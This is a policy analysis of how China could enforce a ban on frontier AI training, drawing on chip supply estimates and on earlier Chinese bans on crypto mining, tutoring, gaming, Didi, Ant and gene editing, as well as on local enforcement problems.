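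Large companies therefore went without chips they wanted for about eight months, even though they had American permission to buy them. This is good evidence that the state can control official purchases through unpublished instructions, but weaker evidence that it could enforce a training ban, because the companies could keep using the chips they already had, buy Chinese ones or rent chips abroad. A ban on new chips would slow the next generation of models but leave 1.8 million H100-equivalents running in China.

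### Unofficial chips and foreign data centres

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence from the Chinese resale market, where journalists found dozens of sellers in 2024. One said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

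Smuggling advanced chips into China breaks American rules, but selling them there is not illegal. The Chinese state has therefore had little reason to look for them, and their owners have had less reason to hide them from it than from the American government. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but China's own customs data include the imports that Malaysia did not record as exports. Some owners' plans for such chips have also been public. Quartz reports that companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in western China.

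A training ban would give owners a reason to hide chips from Beijing, and a seller could move them between provinces without going through customs again. Officials would do best to demand an inventory at the start, while old invoices and customs records still matched what was in the buildings.

Chips abroad are harder for the state to control. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about one million H100-equivalents, but this is its least certain figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million, and the upper figure is roughly everything available for rent. The largest known projects are in South-East Asia, including a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

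ChinaTalk gives a weak reason for doubting that Chinese companies can use these centres for large training runs: signals take too long to travel to and from China. The chips in a run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineers can wait a fraction of a second for signals from the centre. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly already trained Qwen and Doubao models in South-East Asia, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

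Beijing's chip policy may make a ban harder to enforce. ByteDance and Tencent are each allowed to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but the authorities want to keep most of them out of the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Officials told the companies to ship their orders to Hong Kong, where neither has a data centre, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Hong Kong is under Chinese sovereignty, but it has its own customs service and courts. State Grid could not cut power to the chips if the companies later moved them to Malaysia.

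### Telling training from ordinary use

Even in a known data centre, inspectors would have to work out what the chips are doing. According to ChinaTalk, a training cluster runs at full speed for weeks or months, then sits idle or serves users until the next run. ChinaTalk estimates the pool of chips for training at about 128,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that they train for only about four months a year, so inspectors who came at another time could see no training.

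Electricity meters would give some indication of whether a data centre is training a model, because a training run draws a fairly steady load around the clock, while demand for chatbots falls at night. But recommendation systems for videos and shopping also run steadily day and night, and a developer could disguise a training run by filling quiet hours with other work. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise, because the model spends much of this stage producing answers, as it does for customers.

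Records of total computing use also cannot show on their own whether a laboratory is carrying out a banned training run. According to a study by Epoch AI, final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing. A laboratory could therefore be using most of its chips for permitted experiments, and inspectors would need software logs to tell whether some chips were being used together for one large run.

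Developers could also divide a training run among smaller sites. To assemble 30,000 chips while keeping each site below the energy-review threshold of about 400 H100s, a developer would need more than 70 sites and would have to coordinate them over ordinary long-distance connections. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers across three continents, but the training used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit. Splitting a frontier run among a few centres with several thousand chips each would be more realistic, but each centre would be large enough to need an energy review.

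Inspection is more feasible if inspectors concentrate on large sites. A developer needs about 16,000 H100-equivalents at one site to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within six months. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, China has enough computing power for at most 113 such sites, and the real number must be much lower because many chips are in smaller centres. Inspectors could visit that many sites twice a year and compare the chips, power use and software logs with what the operators had declared.

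## How fast and how fully earlier Chinese bans took effect

In 2021, Chinese officials searched the country for large users of computing power to shut down cryptocurrency mining. That year they also banned for-profit school tutoring, cut children's gaming to a few hours a week and removed the country's main ride-hailing app from app stores. These cases can show how quickly and fully a ban takes effect, but they offer little evidence about whether the leadership would order one for AI, since in each case it had already decided to act.

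### Cryptocurrency mining, 2021

Bitcoin mining machines guess numbers, and the owner of the machine that finds a valid one earns new coins. The total number of guesses all machines make per second is called the *hashrate*, usually given in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second, or EH/s. Like AI training, mining requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But mining machines hardly need to communicate with one another, so a mine can be almost any size.

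Officials objected to crypto mining because of coal extraction and financial risk. Bloomberg's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown* (2021) reported that the authorities acted partly because miners' demand for power had encouraged illegal and dangerous coal extraction. The order came from a committee on financial stability under Vice-Premier Liu He, which met on 21 May 2021. The State Council's summary, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), mentioned bitcoin in half a sentence and also covered interest rates, inflation and the stock market.

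The summary set no deadline or penalty, so the provinces had to work out the details. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) lists their orders. Inner Mongolia announced on 25 May that it would supervise data centres, industrial parks and internet cafes. Qinghai closed all mining projects on 9 June, and on 12 June Yunnan set an end-of-month deadline for dealing with its miners' power use. Sichuan then named 26 suspected mining projects and told power companies to cut off their electricity immediately. The machines there shut down early on 20 June, 30 days after Liu's meeting.

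Sichuan mattered because miners moved there every summer for cheap hydropower. Its share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 rainy season, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). So when the province cut the power, much of the industry was just arriving.

Global hashrate reached its lowest point on 27 June, 37 days after the order. The table shows China's share of global hashrate from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's index. The June 2021 figure comes from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022).

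| Month | China's reported share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

About two-fifths of the fall from the 2019 peak came before the ban, so it would be wrong to credit the government with all of it. The index's figure of zero is also misleading because of how the index locates miners.

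Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and divides the rewards. Four pools, with about 37 per cent of the world's hashrate between them, told Cambridge which countries their members connected from. Cambridge then applied those proportions to the whole network. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a server in Germany counted as German. If *s* is China's true share and *d* is the proportion of Chinese computing power that connects through foreign servers, the index reports roughly

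reported share = s × (1 − d)

If every remaining Chinese miner used a foreign server, the index would report zero however much mining went on.

A substantial number of bitcoin miners in China probably kept working through the summer behind foreign servers, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests this explanation because it considers it unlikely that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites in a single month to supply the 30.5 EH/s of computing power that appeared in China in September. Miners had a reason to switch to nearby servers, because a slow connection costs them some rewards.

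Germany and Ireland give a rough idea of how much Chinese mining was disguised as foreign, since Cambridge knows of no significant mining in either country. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) puts their combined share at 9.2 per cent of the world total in August 2021, or about 11 EH/s. Even if all of this was Chinese, it would explain only about a third of the mining that appeared in China a month later. The rest either used servers in other countries or had been switched off and came back.

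The worldwide hashrate is harder to disguise, because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners find valid numbers. It fell 38 per cent in June. If China still had its April share of 46 per cent and mining elsewhere did not change, about five-sixths of Chinese mining stopped. The shutdown was therefore real and very fast, though well short of total. By late December the worldwide hashrate had almost recovered, partly because owners had shipped their machines abroad.

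Beijing tightened the ban on 24 September, 126 days after the first order. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the NDRC prohibited new projects, forbade power companies to supply miners and made the ban a criterion in assessing local governments. It also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other legitimate uses of data centres. Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps* (2021) reports that some miners had posed as data researchers or storage facilities, which made this distinction a practical problem. In June 2022, more than a year after the first order, Shanghai's economy and development commissions were still asking data-centre operators to inspect themselves and sign a pledge that neither they nor their subsidiaries mined.

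Mining in China has never stopped. The newest figures, in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), put China at an estimated 12.2 per cent of the world's hashrate, or about 115 EH/s, the third-largest share after the United States and Russia. That is nearly three times the roughly 40 EH/s that Cambridge's figures imply for January 2022, although the world total grew fivefold over the same period. Much of the growth comes from faster machines, so it does not mean that the number of machines running tripled.

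The two estimates are not strictly comparable. Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners. Luxor's index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the use of software like its own, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Cambridge's newer figures come mainly from a survey of mining companies, which few illegal miners in China would answer. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) warns that such a survey can over-represent those willing to disclose their data.

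Enforcement of the bitcoin mining ban still has some effect five years later. China's bitcoin hashrate was about 145 EH/s in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Philpot attributes part of the decline since then to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices were also closing mines in most countries over the same months.

### For-profit tutoring, 2021

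The government had tried to reduce schoolchildren's workload before. Wei Yi, an education economist at Peking University, lists rules against excessive schoolwork in 2013 and an eighteen-month campaign against tutoring companies that began in 2018. After the 2013 rules, children did less work at school and more outside it. Tutoring kept growing. Parents complained about the cost, and the leadership worried that it discouraged them from having more children.

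On 21 May 2021, a Party reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping called for strict control of tutoring. In June, 全国教育科学规划领导小组办公室 (2021), the national office that plans education research, warned in an internal briefing that inspectors struggled to detect violations and that supervision took too much manual work. An order restricting tutoring still followed on 24 July, 64 days after the commission's meeting. Companies teaching school subjects to children up to about 15 had to become non-profit by the end of the year. They could not raise money on the stock market or teach at weekends or in school holidays, and local governments could not approve new ones.

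The text of the order leaked on 23 July, before it was official. In New York that day, TAL Education's shares fell 71 per cent and New Oriental's fell 54 per cent. The centres took longer to close, according to the Ministry of Education's counts.

| Date of the count | Days since the order | Fall in offline centres | Fall in online companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2021 | 100 | 40% | Nearly half |
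| 21 December 2021 | 150 | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| 28 February 2022 | 219 | 92.1% | 87.1% |

The first count comes from Global Times' *China’s offline tutoring firms decrease by 40%* (2021), the second from the Jiangsu Department of Education (2021) and the third from Global Times' *Private educational institutions in China are slashed by about 90 percent*. Offline centres fell from 124,000 to 9,728 and online companies from 263 to 34. Some places moved faster, including Beijing, which had lost 60 per cent of its tutoring institutions by late October, according to Caixin Global's *Tutoring Institution Numbers Drop in Chinese Cities Piloting Reform* (2021).

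The share of offline centres that had left the market more than doubled in the last 50 days before the December count, as the deadline approached, which suggests that owners used most of the time they had. The counts include businesses that switched to another field, so they overstate how many closed. By early 2022 all 25 listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to these pupils, and officials were supervising 13 billion yuan ($2 billion) of prepaid fees at the remaining non-profits, as China Daily (2022) reported.

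The leadership accepted a large economic loss. New Oriental's founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that the company had dismissed 60,000 people and that its revenue had fallen by 80 per cent and its market value by 90 per cent. The company survived by selling farm products and other goods on livestreams.

Demand for tutoring persisted after the companies disappeared. *School students enjoy winter break as tutoring craze abates* (Zou, 2022) reported that inspectors had closed 10,100 unlicensed centres by 20 February 2022, more than the number of legal centres still open a week later. China Daily's *Gains made in reducing school stress* reported after two years that spending on legal academic tutoring had fallen by 40 per cent, far less than the number of centres had. Perhaps the centres that closed were mostly small, or the survivors took over many of their pupils. The spending figure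 also excludes illegal lessons, which the ministry admitted continued under other names.

Studies of the "double reduction" policy, which restricted homework and private tutoring, report mixed results. Ma's *A Review of the Implementation Effect of the "Double Reduction" Policy* reports shorter homework and fewer tutoring centres in Beijing, but also continued "shadow education" outside the official system. Duke University's *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy* describes extra lessons moving from tutoring centres into public schools. *Double Reduction Policy in Chinese Education* (Shcheglova, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines the perspectives of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and companies, and the HSE Institute of Education's summary of the study calls the short-term outcomes contradictory.

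None of these studies measures the size of the underground market, which would be very difficult to do because a tutor needs only a table and a pupil. The state destroyed the tutoring industry within about seven months but had much less success in stopping people from teaching. A ban on AI training would have to stop the training itself, not just shut down the industry.

### Online games, 2021

On 3 August 2021 a state-run newspaper called games "spiritual opium", and Tencent's shares fell by about 10 per cent during the day. The National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, issued its order on 30 August. From 1 September, companies could let under-18s play online only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. The previous rule, from 2019, had allowed 90 minutes on most days and three hours on holidays.

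Game companies could carry out the order within two days because they already had to check players' names and identity numbers against a state database, and could block children's accounts by changing a setting. Most industries could not act that quickly. By September, under-18s accounted for 0.7 per cent of playing time on Tencent's games in China, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier.

Tencent's figure, like the Cambridge index, can misclassify people. It counts a child who borrows a grandparent's account as an adult, just as the index could count a miner in Sichuan as being in Germany. Within days of the new rule, Chinese journalists found that they could rent an adult's account for two hours for 33 yuan (about $5), and Tencent took action against more than 20 platforms that traded in accounts.

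There is better evidence on the 2019 limits on children's playtime. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play recorded by the software company Unity in the months before and after the limits began. Heavy play did not fall. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be a heavy player's after the change as before it. The data did not include players' ages, so a rise among adults could have hidden a fall among children. The 2021 limits were also much stricter. The result is still a reason not to treat a company's count of children's accounts as a count of children.

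The government also licensed no new games between 22 July 2021 and 11 April 2022, and the domestic market shrank by about 10 per cent in 2022. But existing games stayed on sale during the freeze, and studios could keep developing new ones. A freeze on model filings would similarly leave AI developers free to train models.

### Ant and Didi

The fastest actions were against single companies. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled the payments company Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. On 3 November, ten days after the speech, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised about $34 billion and was two days from completion.

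Ant's payment app kept running throughout. Regulators made the company restructure its lending business, Ma gave up control in January 2023, and the case largely ended that July with a fine of 7.1 billion yuan (about $985 million).

Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested delaying the listing over data security concerns, and that Didi had gone ahead because nobody had ordered it to stop. If so, a leading technology company ignored informal guidance when billions of dollars were at stake. The CAC announced a security review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days later.

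For 561 days, new customers could not sign up for Didi, but existing customers could still order rides. Didi still had revenue of about 141 billion yuan in 2022, roughly a fifth less than the year before, and pandemic lockdowns caused some of that fall. The CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 and let it resume registering new users in January 2023.

In both cases regulators could use a single point of control outside the company. An exchange can refuse to list shares and an app store can remove a product without the company's cooperation. A training run has no such point of control, so the Didi case matters for a training ban mostly as a deterrent, because every large developer now knows what can happen to a company that disregards the CAC's advice.

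### Human gene editing after 2018

China has come closest to banning a line of research in its response to He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen. In November 2018 the public learned that he had altered a gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade this, but they set no criminal penalty.

| Date | Step | Days |
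|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | News of the experiment spreads in China | 0 |
| 29 November 2018 | MOST, the science ministry, orders those involved to stop | 3 |
| 26 February 2019 | Health officials publish a draft regulation on new biomedical technologies | 92 |
| 30 December 2019 | A court sentences He to three years in prison | 399 |
| 1 January 2021 | A Civil Code article on research with human genes and embryos takes effect | 767 |
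| 1 March 2021 | Implanting edited embryos becomes a crime | 826 |
| 1 May 2026 | The State Council's final regulation on new biomedical technologies takes effect | 2,713 |

The state stopped one known scientist, He Jiankui, in three days, but took more than two years to make what he had done a crime. The amendment that created the offence also completed the ban on eating wild animals. The full rules for clinical research took over seven years. Legislators faced no emergency, because He Jiankui's laboratory had closed and other scientists had condemned him. The delay shows how long Chinese officials take to write research rules when they are under no pressure to hurry.

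Prosecutors did not need the new crime to charge He Jiankui. They charged him with practising medicine illegally, since neither he nor his colleagues were qualified doctors. A prosecutor faced with an unauthorised training run might look for a similarly indirect charge, but He's case involved patients and embryos, which medical law already covered, while a training run harms nobody when it takes place.

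More worryingly, the authorities missed He's project for more than two years, although it involved a hospital, several couples and at least two pregnancies. Investigators from Guangdong province found that He had organised it since June 2016, with his own funding and a forged ethics certificate. An American journalist discovered it partly through an entry that He's team had made in a public register of clinical trials. The AI ethics reviews introduced in 2026 similarly rely on project leaders to report their own work.

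China's criminal law bans implanting an edited embryo, but scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they follow the ethical rules, including a limit of 14 days' growth. An equivalent AI law would ban the release of dangerous models but permit research on them. This approach makes sense for embryos because an embryo in a dish cannot become a person unless someone implants it. It would be far less safe for superintelligence if the danger began in the laboratory.

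The only other publicly known birth from an edited embryo in China is a third child from He's own experiment. The absence of further known cases is weak evidence that the ban works, because parents and doctors would have strong reasons to keep another case secret. There is also little money in breaking this ban, whereas a developer that broke a ban on advanced AI could make a fortune if its model was better than its competitors'.

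### Zhang's account of the regulatory cycle

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers an explanation of why Chinese regulation moves in bursts. In *High Wire* (2024), a book about the campaign against technology companies, she describes a system with three characteristics:

- **Hierarchy.** The top leadership decides on the general direction, and agencies below it wait for a signal. They have little reason to pass on bad news or to act against a favoured industry by themselves.
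- **Volatility.** Problems grow because the leadership learns about them late. Once it reacts, agencies compete to show their loyalty and often go further than intended. When the damage becomes obvious, the leadership relaxes its policy.
- **Fragility.** Policies made like this tend to have poor or unintended results, such as frightened investors and problems that come back in another form.

Cryptocurrency mining fits the first two points well. In April 2019 the NDRC proposed adding mining to its list of industries to eliminate, but it left mining off the final list later that year. It added mining only after Liu He's committee called for a crackdown in 2021. Because the NDRC had proposed the same step two years earlier, it clearly had the information and legal powers to act then but lacked a signal from above.

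Gaming policy has also been volatile. In December 2023, after the crackdown and the return of licences, the regulator published draft limits on players' spending. Tencent and other game companies lost about $80 billion in market value within a day. The official in charge reportedly lost his post, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website in January.

Fragility takes a different form in each case. Mining returned and tutoring went underground. Ant and Didi did not really escape control, and regulators got most of what they wanted from them. Zhang sees the later easing in these two cases as the leadership correcting itself, but one could also describe it as the end of a successful investigation. Her account offers no obvious way to tell these apart, since both would look like a harsh order followed by a milder settlement.

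Gene editing does not fit the cycle. The response began with a scandal, as Zhang would expect, but China then steadily tightened the rules and has not relaxed them. The mining ban has also stayed in force for more than five years, although some provinces enforced it badly. China gave up little by banning either activity. The NDRC said in its notice that mining contributed little to the economy, and reproductive gene editing was never an industry.

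China's leadership eased bans soonest where they were expensive. It resumed licensing games after about nine months and let Didi register new users again after eighteen. Reuters reported in 2024 that officials had quietly relaxed enforcement even of the tutoring ban to support jobs, although the law had not changed. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the government would face pressure to ease a ban on AI within a year or two, because AI is worth much more to China than games or ride-hailing and the government has recently been easing its AI rules.

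AI developers would know this history too. A company that expected the ban to last nine months would probably keep its engineers and chips together so that it could resume training the week the ban was lifted. New Oriental did not expect such a reversal in 2021 and changed its business. To have the same effect on AI developers, the leadership would have to convince them that it would not lift the ban.

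### How similar the cases are to AI development

The closest precedents for a ban on AI services are the action against Didi and the freeze on game licences, where regulators needed only a few days and already controlled how the product reached customers. No case closely matches a ban on publishing model weights. The nearest is perhaps He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment, which nobody could undo once the twins were born, just as nobody could recall weights that people had downloaded.

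China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the best precedent for a ban on AI training because officials had to find computers and cut their power. AI training should be easier to find in one respect. A miner can split 30,000 machines among a hundred barns and lose very little, but a developer would have great difficulty training a frontier model on AI chips scattered that way. Violations would be harder to identify, however, because mining machines have no other use, while a data centre with 30,000 AI chips may be entirely legal.

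Incomplete enforcement would also matter more for a ban on AI training than it did for the ban on cryptocurrency mining. Even if a sixth of Chinese miners kept working, the government achieved most of what it wanted, because coal use and financial risk fell roughly in proportion to the drop in mining. A training ban that stopped five of six frontier laboratories would still fail if the remaining one built superintelligence.

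| Case | First visible effect | Largest measured effect | What AI development shares with it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Power cuts in Sichuan after 30 days | World hashrate down 38% in June 2021 | Specialised chips, heavy power use, sites abroad | Small, scattered sites work well for mining |
| Tutoring | Share prices fall a day before the order | 92% fewer offline centres after 219 days | Large private companies, foreign investors, strong demand | Anyone can teach without equipment |
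| Games | Limits on children take effect after 2 days | Under-18s' share of Tencent playing time falls from 6.4% to 0.7% | Licences before release, a few large companies | The rule restricts users and leaves development alone |
| Ant | Listing suspended 10 days after Ma's speech | A $34 billion share sale cancelled | Dependence on official approval to raise money | One transaction, easy to check |
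| Didi | App removed 2 days after the review began | No new users for 561 days | Public products that app stores can remove | The company kept operating |
| Gene editing | Research stopped after 3 days | One laboratory closed, three people convicted | Skilled researchers who can work in secret | Little profit and almost universal condemnation |

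## Local enforcement and ways a ban could be evaded

Some provinces enforced the mining ban badly, and a ban on AI training would depend partly on the same local governments. Beijing would write the order, but officials in places like Hangzhou, Shenzhen or a county in Inner Mongolia would do much of the inspecting.

Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The central government (the principal) gives a task to local officials (the agents), who have other interests and know more about local conditions. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Party links promotion to economic and social targets, which makes local officials work hard to meet them but also gives them a reason to cheat when Beijing can't easily check their figures.

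### What cities gain from AI companies

Shanghai has close ties to its AI developers. Its main state investor signed a cooperation agreement with the model developer StepFun in October 2024 and later became a shareholder, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026), a Reuters report. By August 2026, the investor managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion). One person told Reuters that nearly every AI company in Shanghai sought the support of Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary. If Shanghai's officials had to stop StepFun's largest training run, they would reduce the value of the city's own shares.

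Smaller places compete for AI companies too. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* reported that Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, opened an AI development bureau in December 2025 to attract and support them. The district has nearly 8,000 AI-related businesses. Under a ban, the bureau would probably know more about these businesses than any other local office, but its job is to help them grow. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centres and winning some investments from major cities.

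Many of these places have built more data-centre capacity than they can fill. A Party School newspaper warned in November 2026 that some companies backed by local governments had bought weaker AI chips without properly assessing demand. Only 71.4 per cent of the country's data-centre racks were in use at the end of June, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). A county that borrowed to build a computing centre has little reason to question a paying tenant. But much of the empty space would be useless for a frontier training run, because older data centres often cannot support AI servers.

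Beijing knows that its targets can encourage the wrong behaviour. Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) reports that the Party ran a campaign from February to August 2026 to correct how officials understand good performance, and that Xi called for better assessments. The Party could use these assessments to judge how well officials enforce a training ban, but it would still have to check the results. Wei's *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (2026) reported new cases of falsified figures while the campaign was under way.

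### False readings and central inspections in Hebei and Shandong

Air pollution is the best-measured example of local officials misleading Beijing, because researchers can compare official reports with automatic monitors and satellites. Before reforms began in 2012, local environmental bureaus collected their own readings and sent them to the central government without outside checks. They could leave out the worst days or report lower numbers. By November 2014, a national system was sending readings to Beijing in real time.

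Greenstone and colleagues studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities before and after automation. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre on average, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation. The equipment for measuring PM10 was the same, and satellites showed no sudden change in the air. Of the 74 cities the researchers could assess separately, 33 had clearly under-reported their pollution. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

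Hebei and Shandong, two northern provinces with a lot of heavy industry, show how local protection worked. In 2017 the environment ministry announced that thousands of polluters in the north had faked data or resisted inspectors. The journalist Yan reported that the government of Shijiazhuang, Hebei's capital, had encouraged the installation of polluting new coal furnaces. Radio Free Asia's *China Toughens Punishment For Smog Fraud* reported that a clothing company in Shandong repeatedly restarted production after orders to close. Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data* reported that a steel company in Tangshan, also in Hebei, had fabricated data with the help of an outside monitoring firm. The AI ethics reviews could have the same problem, since a developer may pay the centre that reviews its project.

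The central government responded with inspection teams that bypassed local officials. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) reports that the teams started with a trial in Hebei in December 2015 and covered all 31 mainland provinces within two years. Each team stayed about a month, made unannounced visits and took complaints from residents. The inspections led to penalties for more than 29,000 companies and the detention of 1,527 people, and almost 18,000 officials were held accountable for failures.

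Sulphur dioxide around coal power plants fell by about a quarter while the inspectors were present, then returned to its earlier level within months. About 80 per cent of the plants already had equipment to remove the gas, so they could comply by switching it on and save money later by switching it off. Pollution rebounded fastest at plants owned by the central or a provincial government. City officials had less authority over these plants, and the central government was no longer watching.

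A developer could respond to a short AI inspection in the same way. It would already be saving checkpoints during training, so it could pause a run for a month and then resume from the last checkpoint. To enforce a training ban, inspectors would have to stay at the large sites or return without warning.

Repeated inspections may have a more lasting effect. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses confidential ministry data on industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the central inspections, the firms that contributed most to a city's industrial output broke emission standards more often than others. Afterwards this difference disappeared, apparently because the firms and local officials expected the teams to come back. The ministry could already see the violations before the inspections began, through automatic monitors at these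 firms, but it lacked a way to make local bureaus act on them.

Other studies disagree about how much the inspections achieved. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found lasting reductions, mainly in PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* judged the effect "rather limited" and found no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. The studies use different data and methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

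The reforms did not end false reporting either. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) found that it continued after 2012 and attributed it to the penalties that officials still face for missing targets. *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management* (Hou and Yuan, 2025) reported that central inspectors were still criticising cities in Shandong and Inner Mongolia in June 2025, almost ten years after the Hebei trial.

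A city government that lied about AI training would be harder to catch than one that lied about air pollution. Satellites can measure haze over Shijiazhuang, but their images don't show whether a data centre is being used to train a model or recommend videos.

### The critique of *A Narrow Path*

A critique written for a policy hackathon in 2025 considers how *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan by ControlAI, would work in China. Local protection is also one of its four objections to the plan. ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the plan's first phase would halt work on the most powerful AI for 20 years. Governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

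| Weak point | What could go wrong in China | The critique's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators without independence | Officials and companies press the regulator to overlook small violations until a laboratory is far over the limit | Competence, transparency and outside oversight, as in civil nuclear power |
| Local protection | A city helps its most successful developer delay inspections and filter what regulators see | Central supervision, and international training programmes that also let outsiders observe local officials |
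| Evasion by companies | A developer passes its audits while keeping each declared project under the limit | Technical records of training, secure chips and help from Party committees inside companies |
| National defection | Beijing abandons the treaty once it can make enough advanced chips | Sanctions for leaving, and access to chips, prestige and shared profits for staying |

The objection that Chinese regulators lack independence is weaker for a ban that China's leadership wants, because regulators would then be under pressure to enforce it. In the critique's own example, Ant's cancelled share sale, political pressure made regulators stricter. Their lack of independence would become a problem later, if the leadership lost interest or if ministries responsible for promoting AI could grant exceptions.

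China's nuclear regulation shows that a regulator can be competent without being independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects sites in China alongside two Chinese bodies that sit inside ministries under Party direction. But nuclear reactors are easier to regulate than AI training because they are large, stay in one place and belong to a few state companies, which would gain little by running one in secret. The IAEA's inspection terms also would not work for an AI treaty, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and its weapons programme is exempt.

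The critique's example of evasion is the shopping company Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect user data. The company's internal overseers lacked the independence and technical skill to prevent this. Outside researchers could at least examine the apps, but they could not examine an unreleased model. According to the critique, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also performed nearly as well as much larger Western models with far less training computation. If this continues, a limit fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP will allow more capable models every year, so officials would have to keep lowering it.

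The critique's proposed way to prevent national defection looks weaker than it did in 2025. Access to American chips was supposed to give China a reason to stay in the treaty, but in 2026 Beijing restrained its companies from buying H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Foreign governments would also struggle to tell local evasion from national defection, because Beijing could blame local officials for a forbidden training run that it had approved.

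### Whether inspectors could recognise a forbidden run

Little is publicly known about the size or skills of the CAC's technical staff. The agency's known work on AI models consists mainly of testing chatbots' responses, which is poor preparation for reading the records of a computing cluster.

Other state bodies have more relevant experience. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have trained large models themselves, so their engineers know what a training run involves. But the city of Shanghai, which backs the laboratory, also invests in developers. The association that China created in place of an AI safety institute could bring such experts together, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considered the association's influence inside China uncertain.

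Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreements between leaders achieve little without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. The paper is about US-China talks, but the same would be true of an order from the Standing Committee to Chinese companies.

An experienced engineer with full access to a cluster could probably recognise a large, ordinary training run within a day. The software that assigns work to the chips would show one job using thousands of them for weeks, and the storage system would contain a series of very large checkpoints. Establishing that a smaller, permitted job was part of a forbidden project would take much longer. Inspectors would also depend on managers to show them every cluster and give them complete records.

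China should be able to find enough inspectors. The environment ministry sent 260 people to check 8,500 polluters in 2017, and China has far fewer sites that could host a frontier training run. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder, since most people with the expertise work for the developers. The state could borrow engineers from one company to inspect another. They would be good at spotting false records, but they would also see a competitor's secrets.

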